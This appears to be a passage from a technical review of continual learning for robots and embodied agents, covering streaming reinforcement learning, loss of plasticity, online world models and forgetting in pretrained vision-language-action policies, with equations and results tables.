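The study also makes vision easier than it would be for a real robot. ALFRED agents normally have to mark which pixels belong to the object they want, but this agent only names the object and receives the correct outline. Kim and colleagues made this choice because networks that learn to outline new kinds of object in sequence often do much worse than jointly trained ones. This choice and the frozen image encoder exclude much of the forgetting that could occur in vision, so a robot could gradually lose the ability to pick out a mug on a cluttered counter and still pass this part of the test.

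Because the agent imitates fixed demonstrations, the test also leaves out the feedback loop of reinforcement learning, and the agent never learns to recover from its own mistakes. To demonstrate recovery, the planner would have to make a new plan on the spot after the agent left the expert's path, according to *ALFRED* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset.

### Later work on household streams

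In *Hierarchical-Task-Aware Multi-modal Mixture of Incremental LoRA Experts for Embodied Continual Learning*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same seven behaviours and four room types with a much larger agent, built on the seven-billion-weight language model Llama 2. They split the learning into two levels. In the planning streams, the agent learns to turn a goal and an image into the next instruction, such as "Pick up the blue book that is sitting on the bed". In the action streams, it learns to turn an instruction into movements. A fifth, hybrid stream runs through the other four in turn.

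Their method adds sets of small trainable matrices, called LoRA experts, to a frozen network. It groups inputs by their images and text, and uses the nearest group in place of a task label to choose an expert. Before each new task, it splits the experts' weights into a remainder and a few components that hold most of what the experts have learned. It then freezes those components and trains only the remainder, with a penalty for overlap between the two.

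The table gives final accuracy, followed by forgetting from the best earlier score, for three of the methods.

| | Actions, behaviours | Actions, rooms | Plans, behaviours | Plans, rooms | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EWC** | 62.4, 11.5 | 60.7, 10.2 | 51.6, 10.8 | 53.4, 11.3 | 39.7, 44.6 |
| **CAMA** | 62.9, 11.7 | 60.7, 10.5 | 51.3, 11.0 | 53.2, 10.7 | 39.7, 43.7 |
| **LoRA experts, Jia and colleagues** | 67.9, 3.4 | 64.9, 3.8 | 55.6, 3.1 | 57.7, 1.8 | 53.6, 13.5 |

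CAMA scored about the same as EWC here, although it had been ten points ahead of EWC++ in the original behaviour stream. The two studies used different models and scores, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but CAMA's earlier lead doesn't carry over to every agent. Jia and colleagues don't report results for plain replay, fine-tuning or joint training, so it is hard to judge how much either older method reduced forgetting.

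The hybrid stream caused far more forgetting than the other streams for all three methods. Switching between written plans and movement commands changes the kind of output the model must produce, which is probably more disruptive than a new room. The LoRA experts reduced this forgetting by more than two-thirds. When Jia and colleagues trained the experts without freezing any components, forgetting rose from 13.5 to 38.7, so most of the protection came from freezing.

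However, the method can't be used unchanged on CL-ALFRED's original test. It doesn't need a task label when the agent acts, but its training procedure goes through one known task at a time and splits the weights at the start of each. The scores also measure agreement with the correct instruction or action, not completed jobs, so lower forgetting on this measure might not mean that the agent finishes more jobs. For example, an agent that chose 68% of its actions correctly, with independent errors, would almost never finish a job of 50 steps.

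Other recent work uses similar names for different problems. *Exploratory Retrieval-Augmented Planning For Continual Embodied Instruction Following* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2025) also uses ALFRED, but its agent handles standing orders, such as turning off the light whenever someone watches television. The agent needs an up-to-date record of the house, which it keeps outside the network. *NeSyPr* (Choi, Kim and Woo, 2025) tests an agent on sequences of changing behaviours and environments in two other household simulators. The agent's weights stay fixed during those sequences, and it adapts by storing representations of procedures that succeeded or failed.

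*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It lets agents built on large language models practise two simple household tasks, then gives them a harder one that combines similar steps. The agents completed 3% to 12% of the harder tasks without practice, 16% to 52% with a full record of their practice to consult, and 22% to 38% with only a short summary they had written themselves.

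These results measure how well old experience helps with new tasks. The agents never went back to the simple tasks, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they would have forgotten how to do them. Fixed weights prevent new learning from overwriting old learning, but a robot working in a home for years would accumulate more records than it could consult at once and would have to summarise or discard some. The effect of summarising seems to vary. One model, running in the Codex agent software, completed 52% of the harder tasks with full records and 26% with its summaries, while the same model in different software completed 16% with full records and 34% with summaries.

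## Reinforcement learning from each new moment of experience

At each step of streaming reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a reward and a new observation, updates its weights once from that transition and then discards it. The agents in *EmbodiedCLBench* instead keep records and do not change their weights. Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, argue that streaming suits devices with little memory and applications where privacy matters. Both conditions could apply to a household robot, but it would have no heating examples to replay once learning to carry objects began to damage its ability to heat them.

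### How one transition changes the network

The network estimates $v(s)$, the total discounted reward the agent can expect from situation $s$. After a step that gives reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, the temporal-difference (TD) error is

$$\delta=r+\gamma v(s')-v(s).$$

A positive $\delta$ means the step went better than the network predicted, so the update raises $v(s)$. This update alone credits only the latest situation. If the robot gets a reward for pressing the microwave's start button, it learns nothing on that attempt about the value of having closed the door.

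An eligibility trace $z$ spreads the credit further back. It is a fading sum of past gradients, and the update follows the trace instead of the latest gradient alone:

$$z\leftarrow\gamma\lambda z+\nabla v(s),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha\delta z.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the trace fades. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$, a situation ten steps back still gets about a third as much credit as the current one. The trace needs only one number per weight, however long the episode lasts, and the agent resets it to zero when the episode ends.

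Updates like these often fail in deep networks, a problem that Elsayed and colleagues call the stream barrier. In their tests, a classic streaming method diverged even with a step size of $10^{-11}$. A batch drawn from a large memory averages over many situations, so one odd sample has little effect. A streaming agent uses one sample at a time, and successive gradients can differ greatly in size and direction. The trace can make this worse because gradients add up when a robot's view hardly changes, reaching as much as nine times a single gradient with the settings above.

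### Limiting the size of each step

An update overshoots if it changes the sign of the error on the transition that produced it. If $\delta_+$ is the error on that transition afterwards, the share of the error that the update removes is

$$\xi=\frac{\delta-\delta_+}{\delta}\approx\alpha\,z\cdot\big(\nabla v(s)-\gamma\nabla v(s')\big),$$

and a value above 1 means overshooting. Computing $\xi$ exactly would take extra passes through the network. Elsayed and colleagues instead assume that every entry of the bracketed difference lies between −1 and 1, which is plausible when neighbouring situations have similar gradients. Then $\xi$ is at most $\alpha\lVert z\rVert_1$, where $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the trace. Their rule, Overshooting-bounded Gradient Descent (ObGD), keeps this well below 1:

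$$\alpha\leftarrow\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa\,\max(|\delta|,1)\,\lVert z\rVert_1},\ \alpha\right).$$

They suggest a starting $\alpha$ of 1 and a safety factor $\kappa$ of 2 for the value network and 3 for the policy network.

For example, suppose $v=w\cdot x$ with both weights at zero, $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0.8$. The robot sees the same view of the microwave, $x=(1,0.5)$, for three steps, then gets a reward of 2 and the episode ends. The first two steps have no error, so the weights don't change, but the trace grows to $2.44x=(2.44,1.22)$ by the third. At that step $\delta=2$, so with $\alpha=1$ the update adds $(4.88,2.44)$ to the weights. This raises the estimate to 6.1 and changes the error from 2 to −4.1.

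The bounded rule gives $\alpha=1/(2\times2\times3.66)\approx0.068$. The weights change by $(0.33,0.17)$, which raises the estimate to 0.42 and reduces the error to 1.58. The table shows the error if the robot repeats the same episode.

| | Start | After 1 episode | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed step size of 1** | 2 | −4.1 | 8.4 | −17.2 | 35.3 |
| **Bounded step size** | 2 | 1.58 | 1.17 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

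The rule also limits the absolute changes to all the weights in a single update to a total of at most $1/\kappa$, so an error of 20 has no more effect than an error of 1. This doesn't stop forgetting, because a thousand updates from carrying boxes could still move the weights by a total of 500 in a direction that ruins performance on heating.

Besides bounding steps, Elsayed and colleagues start with most weights, typically 90%, at zero so that dissimilar inputs interfere less. They normalise the values inside each layer and rescale observations and rewards using running statistics. With one group of settings, their streaming agent learned from fewer steps than PPO, a common batch method, in three simulated tasks with walking or standing robots. In a later revision, they report an agent that learned Pong from pixels on a microcontroller.

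In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) choose the step size to produce a desired change in the network's output. Without a trace, their rule is $\alpha=\eta/\lVert\nabla v(s)\rVert^2$, which moves $v(s)$ by a fraction $\eta$ of the error. Their agent reached an average return of 6,227 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 4,920 for the earlier streaming agent. It also used less than a hundredth as much computation per update as SAC, a standard replay-based method.

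Sharifnassab and colleagues acknowledge that a small gradient in the current situation produces a large step, which can cause large unintended changes elsewhere. Even a moderate step can do this. In the earlier two-input example, one step halved B's error, as this rule is designed to do with $\eta=0.5$, but also nearly halved A's output. They tried a safeguard against such side effects, but it didn't help on their benchmarks.

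### When a network can no longer learn

A network that has trained for a long time can also lose its ability to learn anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this loss from forgetting, which concerns performance on old examples. A robot that has forgotten how to heat food may relearn it quickly, but one that has lost plasticity learns to wash dishes more slowly than a new robot would, or never learns, even if it can still heat food perfectly.

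"Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning" reports that deep networks can gradually lose their ability to learn new tasks. In one test, image classifiers learned to distinguish thousands of pairs of object types, such as cats and houses, one pair at a time. The pairs were equally hard on average, so any decline in accuracy on the current pair had to come from the network. Accuracy on early pairs reached up to 88%, but by the 2,000th pair the deep networks did little better than a linear model, and some did worse. In another test, closer to a robot's stream of experience, a network saw each image of a scrambled digit once, with no signal when the scrambling changed. Its accuracy improved over the first few tasks and then fell steadily.

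Loss of plasticity can also ruin a skill the agent is still practising. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO on a floor that never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed in every episode. This might look like forgetting from the success rate alone, but no new task had replaced the old one. Most of the network's units had become inactive, and its weights had kept growing.

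#### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues propose resetting a few little-used units during ordinary training. Each unit $i$ has a running score

$$u_i\leftarrow0.99\,u_i+0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|,$$

where $h_i$ is its output and the $w_{ik}$ are its weights to the next layer. At intervals the algorithm takes the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random input weights and sets its output weights to zero. The new unit therefore has no immediate effect on the network, and a grace period protects it from another reset while it learns. In one test, a layer of 512 units lost about one unit every 200 updates. This method kept the image classifiers learning over 5,000 pairs, and combined with a slight pull of all weights towards zero it kept the ant walking.

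The same score could make a robot forget. Suppose some units respond only when the robot heats food. While it carries boxes, their output is zero, so their scores shrink by 1% per step and fall below 1% of their starting value within 500 steps, or about half a minute for a robot that updates 15 times a second. The algorithm would then treat the heating units as unused, and at one reset per 200 updates it could replace 200 of them in about 45 minutes. Averaging over a longer period would protect them for longer, but would also keep useless units.

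Pulling all weights towards zero has a similar drawback, because training on carrying does not counteract the shrinkage of weights that only heating needs. Protecting old skills can also reduce plasticity, as the weight penalties in Continual World did. The experiments by Dohare and colleagues don't measure damage to old skills. In the test with pairs of classes, the network was scored only on the current pair, and in a third experiment, on CIFAR-100, it was deliberately kept training on the old classes.

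### A four-legged robot that adapts to sudden changes

In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues at Yale (2026) tested whether streaming updates can adapt a robot policy that is already trained. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk to within 35 centimetres of a goal. Its policy first learned this task with batch PPO in many parallel simulations. The policy then trained on one transition at a time, for 500,000 steps with nothing changed and then for 1.5 million steps after one abrupt change.

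In one scenario, the back left leg got stuck. In another, the goals moved three metres to the side. In the third, the floor became slippery. The paper gives the new friction coefficient as −1.8, which is physically impossible, so it is unclear what kind of floor the simulator produced.

The researchers compared five variants of the streaming agent. One used Adam, a standard optimiser, and another used ObGD. The other three used an adaptive version of ObGD that also scales each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients. One of these three added continual backpropagation, and another added layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer. The researchers ran each variant with five random seeds and paused learning every 10,000 steps to test the robot in 50 episodes. The table gives the highest success rate in any test after the change, followed by the average over all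 those tests, both in per cent.

| | Stuck leg | Shifted goals | Changed floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adam** | 18.8, 8.0 | 10.8, 2.6 | 3.2, 0.3 |
| **ObGD** | 93.6, 64.4 | 80.8, 30.6 | 42.0, 11.3 |
| **Adaptive ObGD** | 96.8, 74.7 | 65.6, 18.1 | 36.8, 9.7 |
| **Adaptive ObGD, continual backpropagation** | 92.0, 69.7 | 60.4, 24.6 | 34.4, 14.7 |
| **Adaptive ObGD, layer normalisation** | 86.4, 53.8 | 84.8, 43.6 | 67.6, 27.8 |
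| **Batch PPO** | 41.2, 11.1 | 6.0, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.0 |
| **Pretrained policy, no further learning** | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The largest gain was about 90 percentage points, from 6% to 96.8% with a stuck leg. That figure overstates typical performance because it uses the best of 150 tests in each run. The averages are lower partly because they include the period just after the change and partly because performance fluctuated. With a stuck leg, ObGD's success rate changed by an average of 12 points from one test to the next, compared with 7 for the adaptive version.

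The four variants with bounded steps clearly beat batch PPO, even when PPO skipped the 500,000 unchanged steps and could use a higher learning rate. It is harder to tell how much the bound itself contributed. The Adam variant had no eligibility traces, so it differed from the others in two ways. The variant with layer normalisation also started from its own pretrained policy. Its strong results contrast with Dohare and colleagues' finding that normalisation worsened the loss of plasticity, although they used different networks and tasks.

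The continual backpropagation variant lost the most performance during the 500,000 steps when nothing had changed, but it was the first to recover meaningfully when the goals moved.

Manipulation was harder than walking. The settings that worked for walking made every policy diverge, so the researchers had to retune $\kappa$ extensively. When a robot arm had to push a cube to a goal 15 centimetres from the usual one, the variant with layer normalisation peaked at 78.4% success but averaged only 23.3%, because success with every variant fell to around 20% after the peak. A humanoid with impaired joints that had to move a box reached 24.8% at best, compared with 8% before adapting.

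#### The missing retest

Vitchutripop and colleagues measured adaptation and explicitly left forgetting out of scope. They never freed the stuck leg or moved the goals back, so their results don't show whether the robot that learned to limp could still walk normally.

A simple retest would measure forgetting. After the 1.5 million steps, the experimenters would restore the original conditions, freeze the weights and run the usual 50 episodes. Forgetting would be the drop from the score just before the change. A control robot should spend the same 1.5 million steps under the original conditions, since some policies got worse even when the conditions stayed the same. The experimenters could then switch learning back on and compare how quickly the robot regained its old skill with how quickly it had adapted to the change.

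The goal and friction scenarios would also test different things. The policy receives the goal's position as an input, so one set of weights could handle both the old and the new goals, and a drop in performance on the old goals would be real interference. The policy doesn't receive the floor's friction, so if the two floors need different ways of walking, the robot may have to replace one with the other unless it can infer the floor from how its body moves.

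### Learning how the world works instead of what to do

The Online Agent in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) learns a world model, which predicts how an action will change the current state, and plans with it instead of training a policy. The agent samples 150 sequences of 15 actions, predicts the reward each would bring, and samples again around the best sequences. After three rounds, it carries out the first action of the best plan, then plans again. When the task changes, the agent receives a new reward function, but its knowledge of how objects move stays useful.

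The model has one trainable layer, with weights $W$. A fixed random transformation turns the state and action into a long list of features $\phi$, most of them zero, and the model predicts the change in state $y$ as $\phi^\top W$. After each step the agent updates the same two running sums as DuoCL, adding $\phi\phi^\top$ to $G$ and $\phi y^\top$ to $C$. The best weights for all the data so far are then $W=(G+\tfrac1\lambda I)^{-1}C$, where a larger $\lambda$ now means a weaker penalty on large weights. The least-squares fit needs only these two sums, so the agent can discard each transition and still get the same weights as if it had kept them all.

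The two-input example makes this concrete. Input A, $(1,0)$, needs an output of 1, and input B, $(0.6,0.8)$, needs −1. Leaving out the small penalty, the sums are

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\-0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

and solving for the weights gives $(1,-2)$, which is right for both inputs. Gradient training on A and then B ended at $(0.04,-1.28)$ and lost A. Here, another hundred examples of B would leave the answer at $(1,-2)$.

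Solving for every weight at every step would take too long. With the settings that Liu and colleagues used, the model has 24,300 features, of which about 1,200 are active at a time. The agent therefore updates only the weights $W_s$ of the active features and holds the others, $W_{\bar s}$, fixed:

$$W_s\leftarrow\left(G_{ss}+\tfrac1\lambda I\right)^{-1}\left(C_s-G_{s\bar s}W_{\bar s}\right).$$

This gives the best values for the active weights, given the current values of the inactive ones. The result only approximates the full fit, because the inactive weights may be slightly out of date.

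#### What the regret bound promises

Regret is the model's total prediction error minus that of the best fixed weights, which someone could choose only after seeing all the data. Liu and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the sparse updates have a regret of at most

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{K^2D\log T}\right),$$

where $D$ is the number of features and $K$ the number active at once. Going from a thousand steps to a million raises this bound by only about 40%, so the average excess error per step shrinks towards zero. But $\sqrt{K^2D}$ is already about 187,000 with their settings, which makes the bound a statement about the long run. The square-root form also depends on choosing $\lambda$ to suit $T$. With $\lambda$ fixed, the bound grows with $\log T$, which is still slow.

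The proof assumes bounded weights, bounded non-negative targets and a large enough $K$. It also assumes that the features of every possible input stay close to the average of those seen so far, within a distance that shrinks as $1/(\lambda t)$. Liu and colleagues call their assumptions mild, and suggest that the last one holds if the agent explores near what it already knows. A robot that turns from a button to a door across the table is not doing that. The theorem is therefore least likely to apply when the task changes, which is when forgetting is most likely. The full least-squares fit keeps old data without any of these assumptions, but the case for the sparse version depends on the experiments.

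### Results on Continual Bench

Liu and colleagues built a new test, Continual Bench, because they found physical contradictions in Continual World, where the same input numbers describe a door handle in one task and a drawer handle in another. The door handle moves in an arc and the drawer handle in a straight line, so no single model can predict both without knowing the task. Continual Bench puts six tasks around one robot arm, including picking up a block, opening a door and closing a window. Each object has its own place in a list of 26 numbers that describes the whole scene.

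The agents learned six tasks one after another, over 600 episodes in total. The table gives, in per cent, final success averaged over all six tasks and the average shortfall from perfect success on the current task during learning, which Liu and colleagues also call regret. The SAC agents learn a policy and values without a world model.

| | Final success | Shortfall while learning |
|---|---|---|
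| **SAC, sequential fine-tuning** | 0.7 | 67.7 |
| **SAC, replay** | 37.3 | 78.0 |
| **SAC, all past data** | 41.5 | 77.6 |
| **Deep world model, sequential fine-tuning** | 24.9 | 37.7 |
| **Deep world model, Synaptic Intelligence** | 40.0 | 33.6 |
| **Deep world model, replay of 10,000 samples** | 61.8 | 30.8 |
| **Deep world model, all past data** | 73.1 | 31.0 |
| **Online Agent** | 72.9 | 27.6 |

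The Online Agent matched a deep model that kept every transition and retrained on all of them. Its lower shortfall may partly reflect more frequent updates, since it learned at every step and the deep models learned only every 250 steps. SAC did much worse even with all past data, so most of its deficit came from learning the tasks poorly.

The agent's world model received no task boundaries, but the agent did receive a formula for the reward in each task, which it also needed at test time to plan. A household robot would have to turn "heat the mug" into such a formula by itself.

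Perfect memory is also a drawback if the world changes. Suppose the Online Agent controlled the Yale robot and had learned from 500,000 steps with a healthy leg. After 10,000 steps with the leg stuck, the new data would make up only 2% of its sums, and where the old and new data conflict, the agent would still predict mostly healthy movement. Fading the old sums would speed up adaptation, but the agent would forget what the healthy leg could do.

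### Whether this can work with camera images

Liu and colleagues state that their model handles only state inputs of moderate size. Continual Bench uses 26 numbers for the state and four for the action, while a 224 × 224 colour image contains about 150,000 numbers. More features might help, but the size of $G$ grows with the square of the number of features. $G$ already has about 590 million entries, which take up 2.4 gigabytes if the agent stores it in full.

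Size may be the smaller problem. In Continual Bench, one input is always the block's height. In an image, a mug that moves a few centimetres changes many pixels, and fixed random features cannot be trained to recognise it as the same mug. The model would also have to predict the next image well enough to plan 15 steps ahead.

A large pretrained vision network could turn each image into a few hundred useful numbers, and the running sums would remain valid as long as that network stayed frozen. The robot could then learn how familiar-looking objects behave without forgetting, but it couldn't improve its vision. If it retrained the vision network, the old sums would describe features the network no longer produces, and the robot would need stored images to rebuild the sums. Images also don't show some things that matter in a kitchen, such as whether soup is hot, so a planner would need some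 memory of whether the microwave had run.

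## Large pretrained robot policies

Engineers who adapt a large pretrained robot policy usually keep training at least part of it on each new job. A policy that can already recognise and grasp mugs may need only a small change to learn the next job, so it may also forget less. Recent experiments support this, but mostly for policies that also replay some old data.

### How much pretraining helps on LIBERO

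In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Huihan Liu and colleagues trained two VLA models, GR00T N1.5 and Pi0, on four groups of ten simulated LIBERO tasks, one task at a time. Each model has about three billion weights. For comparison, they trained policies with 15 to 26 million weights and no pretraining on robot data.

With 1,000 stored moments from each old task, about a fifth of that task's data, the large models forgot almost nothing. Their negative backward transfer (NBT), the average fall in success on a task after the model has learned it, was 0.027 for GR00T and −0.016 for Pi0, compared with 0.245 for a small transformer. Pi0's negative value means that it improved slightly on old tasks. The large models also learned the tasks better initially, with average success of 92% for GR00T and 77% for Pi0, compared with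 59% for the transformer.

Without replay, this resistance disappeared. On LIBERO-Object, NBT was 0.75 for GR00T and 0.70 for Pi0, although both had learned the tasks with over 90% success. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) hardly helped, with NBT between 0.54 and 0.77 across the two models and two groups of tasks.

GR00T lost most of its old skills even though its image and language networks stayed frozen and only the part that produces movements changed.

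The next table shows how NBT varied with memory size. The first number in each cell is the average for LIBERO-Spatial, Object and Goal, and the second is for the ten long tasks.

| Stored moments per old task | GR00T | Pi0 | Small transformer | Small diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 0.02, 0.06 | 0.00, −0.07 | 0.26, 0.19 | 0.10, 0.20 |
| **100** | 0.18, 0.53 | 0.12, 0.23 | 0.46, 0.38 | 0.52, 0.59 |
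| **10** | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.58, 0.53 | 0.71, 0.34 | 0.78, 0.54 |

Pretraining helped most with 100 stored moments. With that many, GR00T had a higher NBT than the small transformer on the long tasks, but it had started from 85% success and the transformer from 40%. GR00T lost about three-fifths of what it had learned, while the transformer lost nearly all of it.

With ten stored moments, every policy forgot severely. Half of each training batch came from memory, so Pi0 replayed each of the ten moments from its first task about 4,000 times while learning its second. Ten moments cover very little of a task, and repeating them does not add coverage.

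#### Pretraining or size

The large models differ from the small ones in both size and pretraining. To separate their effects, Huihan Liu and colleagues trained three versions of Pi0: one with the usual pretraining on images, text and robot data, one pretrained only on images and text, and one that started from random weights.

With 1,000 stored moments, none of the three forgot much. Their average NBT was −0.03, 0.02 and −0.04, respectively. But the version without pretraining reached only 66% success on new tasks, while the other two reached 86% and 90%. The size of the version without pretraining probably explains part of its low forgetting, because smaller versions of Pi0 that also started from random weights had NBT of up to 0.11.

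Pretraining made a larger difference when the memory was small. With only ten moments stored per task on LIBERO-Object, all three versions forgot, but the one whose pretraining included robot data forgot least and later recovered some of its success on a few old tasks.

Differences of a few hundredths in NBT mean little in these tests. Pi0's NBT on LIBERO-Goal is −0.005 in one comparison and −0.097 in another, though the setup appears to be the same.

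#### How fast the lost skills return

Pi0 also relearned old tasks quickly. The researchers trained the policy on the old task again, starting with the backbone it had after training on the next task. Pi0 regained its earlier best score in 6% to 11% of the original training time. The small transformer needed 33% of the original time on LIBERO-Goal, but 136% to 187% on the other three groups.

This suggests that much of Pi0's old skill survived in its weights. General practice on LIBERO is a less likely explanation, because Pi0 had usually learned several other tasks before it first trained on the old one. But the study didn't compare Pi0 with a copy that had never trained on the old task, so it can't rule this out.

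Relearning also used the old task's entire dataset. A household robot that still had all its heating demonstrations could have avoided most of the forgetting by replaying them.

### Forgetting on a real robot

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two physical robot arms. They used Pi0.5, a later model from the same family as Pi0, and collected 4,000 demonstrations of ten tasks. Five tasks need one arm: stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. The other five, such as folding a T-shirt or packing a bag into a box, need both arms.

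The robot learned each group of five tasks as a separate stream. The table gives the average score on all five tasks at the end of the stream, followed by the average change in score on earlier tasks since the robot learned them. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit, so they aren't success rates.

| | One-arm tasks | Two-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate model for each task** | 86.9 | 88.0 |
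| **Joint training** | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| **Sequential fine-tuning** | 31.4, −81.0 | 38.3, −68.6 |
| **Replay** | 97.2, +1.5 | 97.2, +1.9 |

After sequential fine-tuning on the one-arm tasks, the robot scored 20 on the first task, stacking bowls, which means it completed on average less than one of the four steps per attempt. It scored zero on hanging up the cup.

Replay beat joint training even though both used 24,000 training steps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that learning all the tasks at once causes conflicts between them. In the one-arm stream, however, most of the gap comes from the button-pressing task, where joint training scored 33 and replay scored 100. Without that task, joint training averages 94.9 and replay 96.5. The experiments used a single random seed, so an unlucky joint run could also explain the gap.

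#### Where the two studies agree

Zhu and colleagues conclude that real-world data cause more forgetting than earlier simulations suggested, but their numbers without replay don't show a large difference. The real robot lost 81 and 69 points, while the NBT of GR00T and Pi0 in simulation corresponds to losses of 56 to 76 points. The real-robot figures also come only from the final test, when forgetting has had the most time to build up, and they include partial credit. Both studies found severe forgetting without replay and almost none with enough of it.

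Their results seem to conflict for very small memories. The smallest memory in both was nominally 0.2% of a task's data. With this memory, the large models forgot severely in simulation, but on the real robot the average loss in the one-arm stream was only about nine points.

The difference may come from what each memory held. The simulated policies stored ten separate moments per task, while the real robot always kept at least one whole demonstration. A ten-second demonstration recorded at 30 frames a second contains 300 moments, which cover the task from start to finish. A household robot may therefore do better to keep one complete example of heating soup than a few scattered moments.

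Replay frequency also mattered. With the largest memory, which held 100 demonstrations in total, performance on old tasks fell by an average of 21 points when the robot replayed demonstrations in 5% of training steps. Replay in 20% of steps eliminated this loss. Replay in 50% of steps improved performance on old tasks by nearly nine points, but the robot learned new tasks less well.

#### Problems that simulation can hide

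Zhu and colleagues object to tests on LIBERO because its tasks resemble one another, the models may have seen LIBERO data in pretraining, and experimenters often use information from future tasks to scale the robot's actions.

The last problem is how a policy's outputs are scaled. They are usually numbers in a standard range, which software converts into movements using statistics from the training data. If each task has its own statistics, an output of 1 might mean a movement of ten centimetres in one task and four in the next. The policy's old outputs would then produce the wrong movements even if its weights hadn't changed. Calculating the statistics from all the tasks in advance avoids this, but a robot has no data from tasks it hasn't met yet.

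The real robot did best when it kept the first task's statistics for the whole stream. This works only if the first task includes a wide enough range of movements.

In a third stream, one-arm and two-arm tasks alternated. With the replay settings that had worked before, learning a one-arm task badly damaged the two-arm skills. The researchers think one-arm training teaches the policy to keep the other arm still. They raised the share of replay steps to 30% and replayed two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm ones, which reduced the average loss to 2.7 points over ten tasks. A robot without task labels could adjust its replay similarly, because its recorded actions show whether both arms moved.

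### Reinforcement learning over successive tasks

A robot trained on demonstrations may succeed at inserting a plug most of the time, and reinforcement learning can then make it more reliable. The robot has to keep this improvement when it moves on to another task.

#### ACCRUE

*ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts a small trainable policy on top of a large pretrained one. The large policy proposes a short sequence of movements $\tilde a$, and the small policy, called the actor, adjusts it. A second small network, the critic, estimates the value $Q$ of the adjusted sequence $a$. Both small networks carry over from one task to the next, so later tasks can build on earlier practice.

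At the start of each new task, ACCRUE does the following:

1. It fine-tunes the large policy on the demonstrations from every task so far, then freezes it.
2. It runs the previous actor on stored situations $s_j$ from old tasks and records the outputs $\hat a_j$.
3. It trains the critic only on experience from the new task.
4. It trains the actor to improve at the new task while still giving the recorded outputs in the old situations.

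The actor's loss for one new and one stored situation is

$$-Q(s,a,\tilde a)+\beta\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert \pi_\theta(s_j,\tilde a_j)-\hat a_j\rVert^2.$$

The first term favours movements with a high estimated value, and the second keeps the actor close to the large policy's proposal. The third term, distillation, preserves old behaviour without using the critic to evaluate it.

The table shows results for three simulated assembly tasks: inserting a peg, meshing gears and threading a nut. The results are averages over four task orders and four random seeds.

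| | NBT | Final success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Large policy alone, without reinforcement learning** | – | 68.7 |
| **Small networks, no protection against forgetting** | 0.43 | 68.5 |
| **Small networks with EWC** | 0.22 | 60.3 |
| **Small networks with ordinary replay** | 0.52 | 62.6 |
| **ACCRUE** | 0.07 | 91.7 |
| **Separate copy of the small networks for each task** | – | 91.9 |
| ***Simple Recipe Works*, on-policy training** | 0.04 | 59.4 |

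Ordinary replay did worse than no protection. It trained the actor on old situations using a critic that had since adapted to a different task. This resembles the earlier example in which a wrong value for the microwave's start button spoils what the robot learns about closing the door.

The on-policy method from *Simple Recipe Works* forgot the least but ended with lower performance than the large policy alone. It had the same limited number of practice steps as the other methods, and on-policy methods can't reuse old experience, so it probably had too little practice to improve. Its low forgetting in this test is therefore only weak evidence that it protects against forgetting.

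On real robots, ACCRUE learned one sequence of three insertion tasks and another of five assembly tasks. To reach 19 successes in 20 attempts, it needed 31% to 69% less robot time than training new small networks for each task. When the researchers retested earlier tasks after each new one, the robot succeeded in at least 18 of 20 attempts every time.

ACCRUE needs known task boundaries and identities. The boundaries determine when it fine-tunes the large policy, when it records the old actor's outputs, and which episodes it stores. It also performs better when it keeps all the old demonstrations. In one simulated sequence, final success fell from 96% to 89% when the large policy kept only 5% of them.

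The actor's replay memory can be fairly small. In one test, final success was 85% with ten stored episodes per task, 93% with 100 and 90% with 200. Kim and colleagues take the drop at 200 as evidence that more replay isn't always better. But the same sequence with 100 episodes reached 96% in another of their tests, so the three-point drop may be due to chance.

#### CIDER

CIDER, the method that kept all six real-robot tasks at 100% success, uses distillation to protect old skills, much as ACCRUE does. However, it doesn't start from a large pretrained robot policy. Its network is small, and only the image encoder was pretrained, on ordinary photographs.

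The robot learned each task in about 10 to 20 minutes, with a person correcting it when necessary. Li and colleagues also trained six separate expert policies and then distilled them into one network, which averaged only 51% success. They suggest that the experts had learned incompatible visual representations, whereas CIDER's single policy changed gradually.

CIDER uses task boundaries to freeze its old policy and divide its memory by task. Its network receives no task label, but an operator has to say which task is active so that the software can crop the camera images correctly.

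Dividing the memory by task affected final success, which was 100% when each old task had an equal chance of supplying the next training batch but fell to 78% when larger archives supplied more of the training data.

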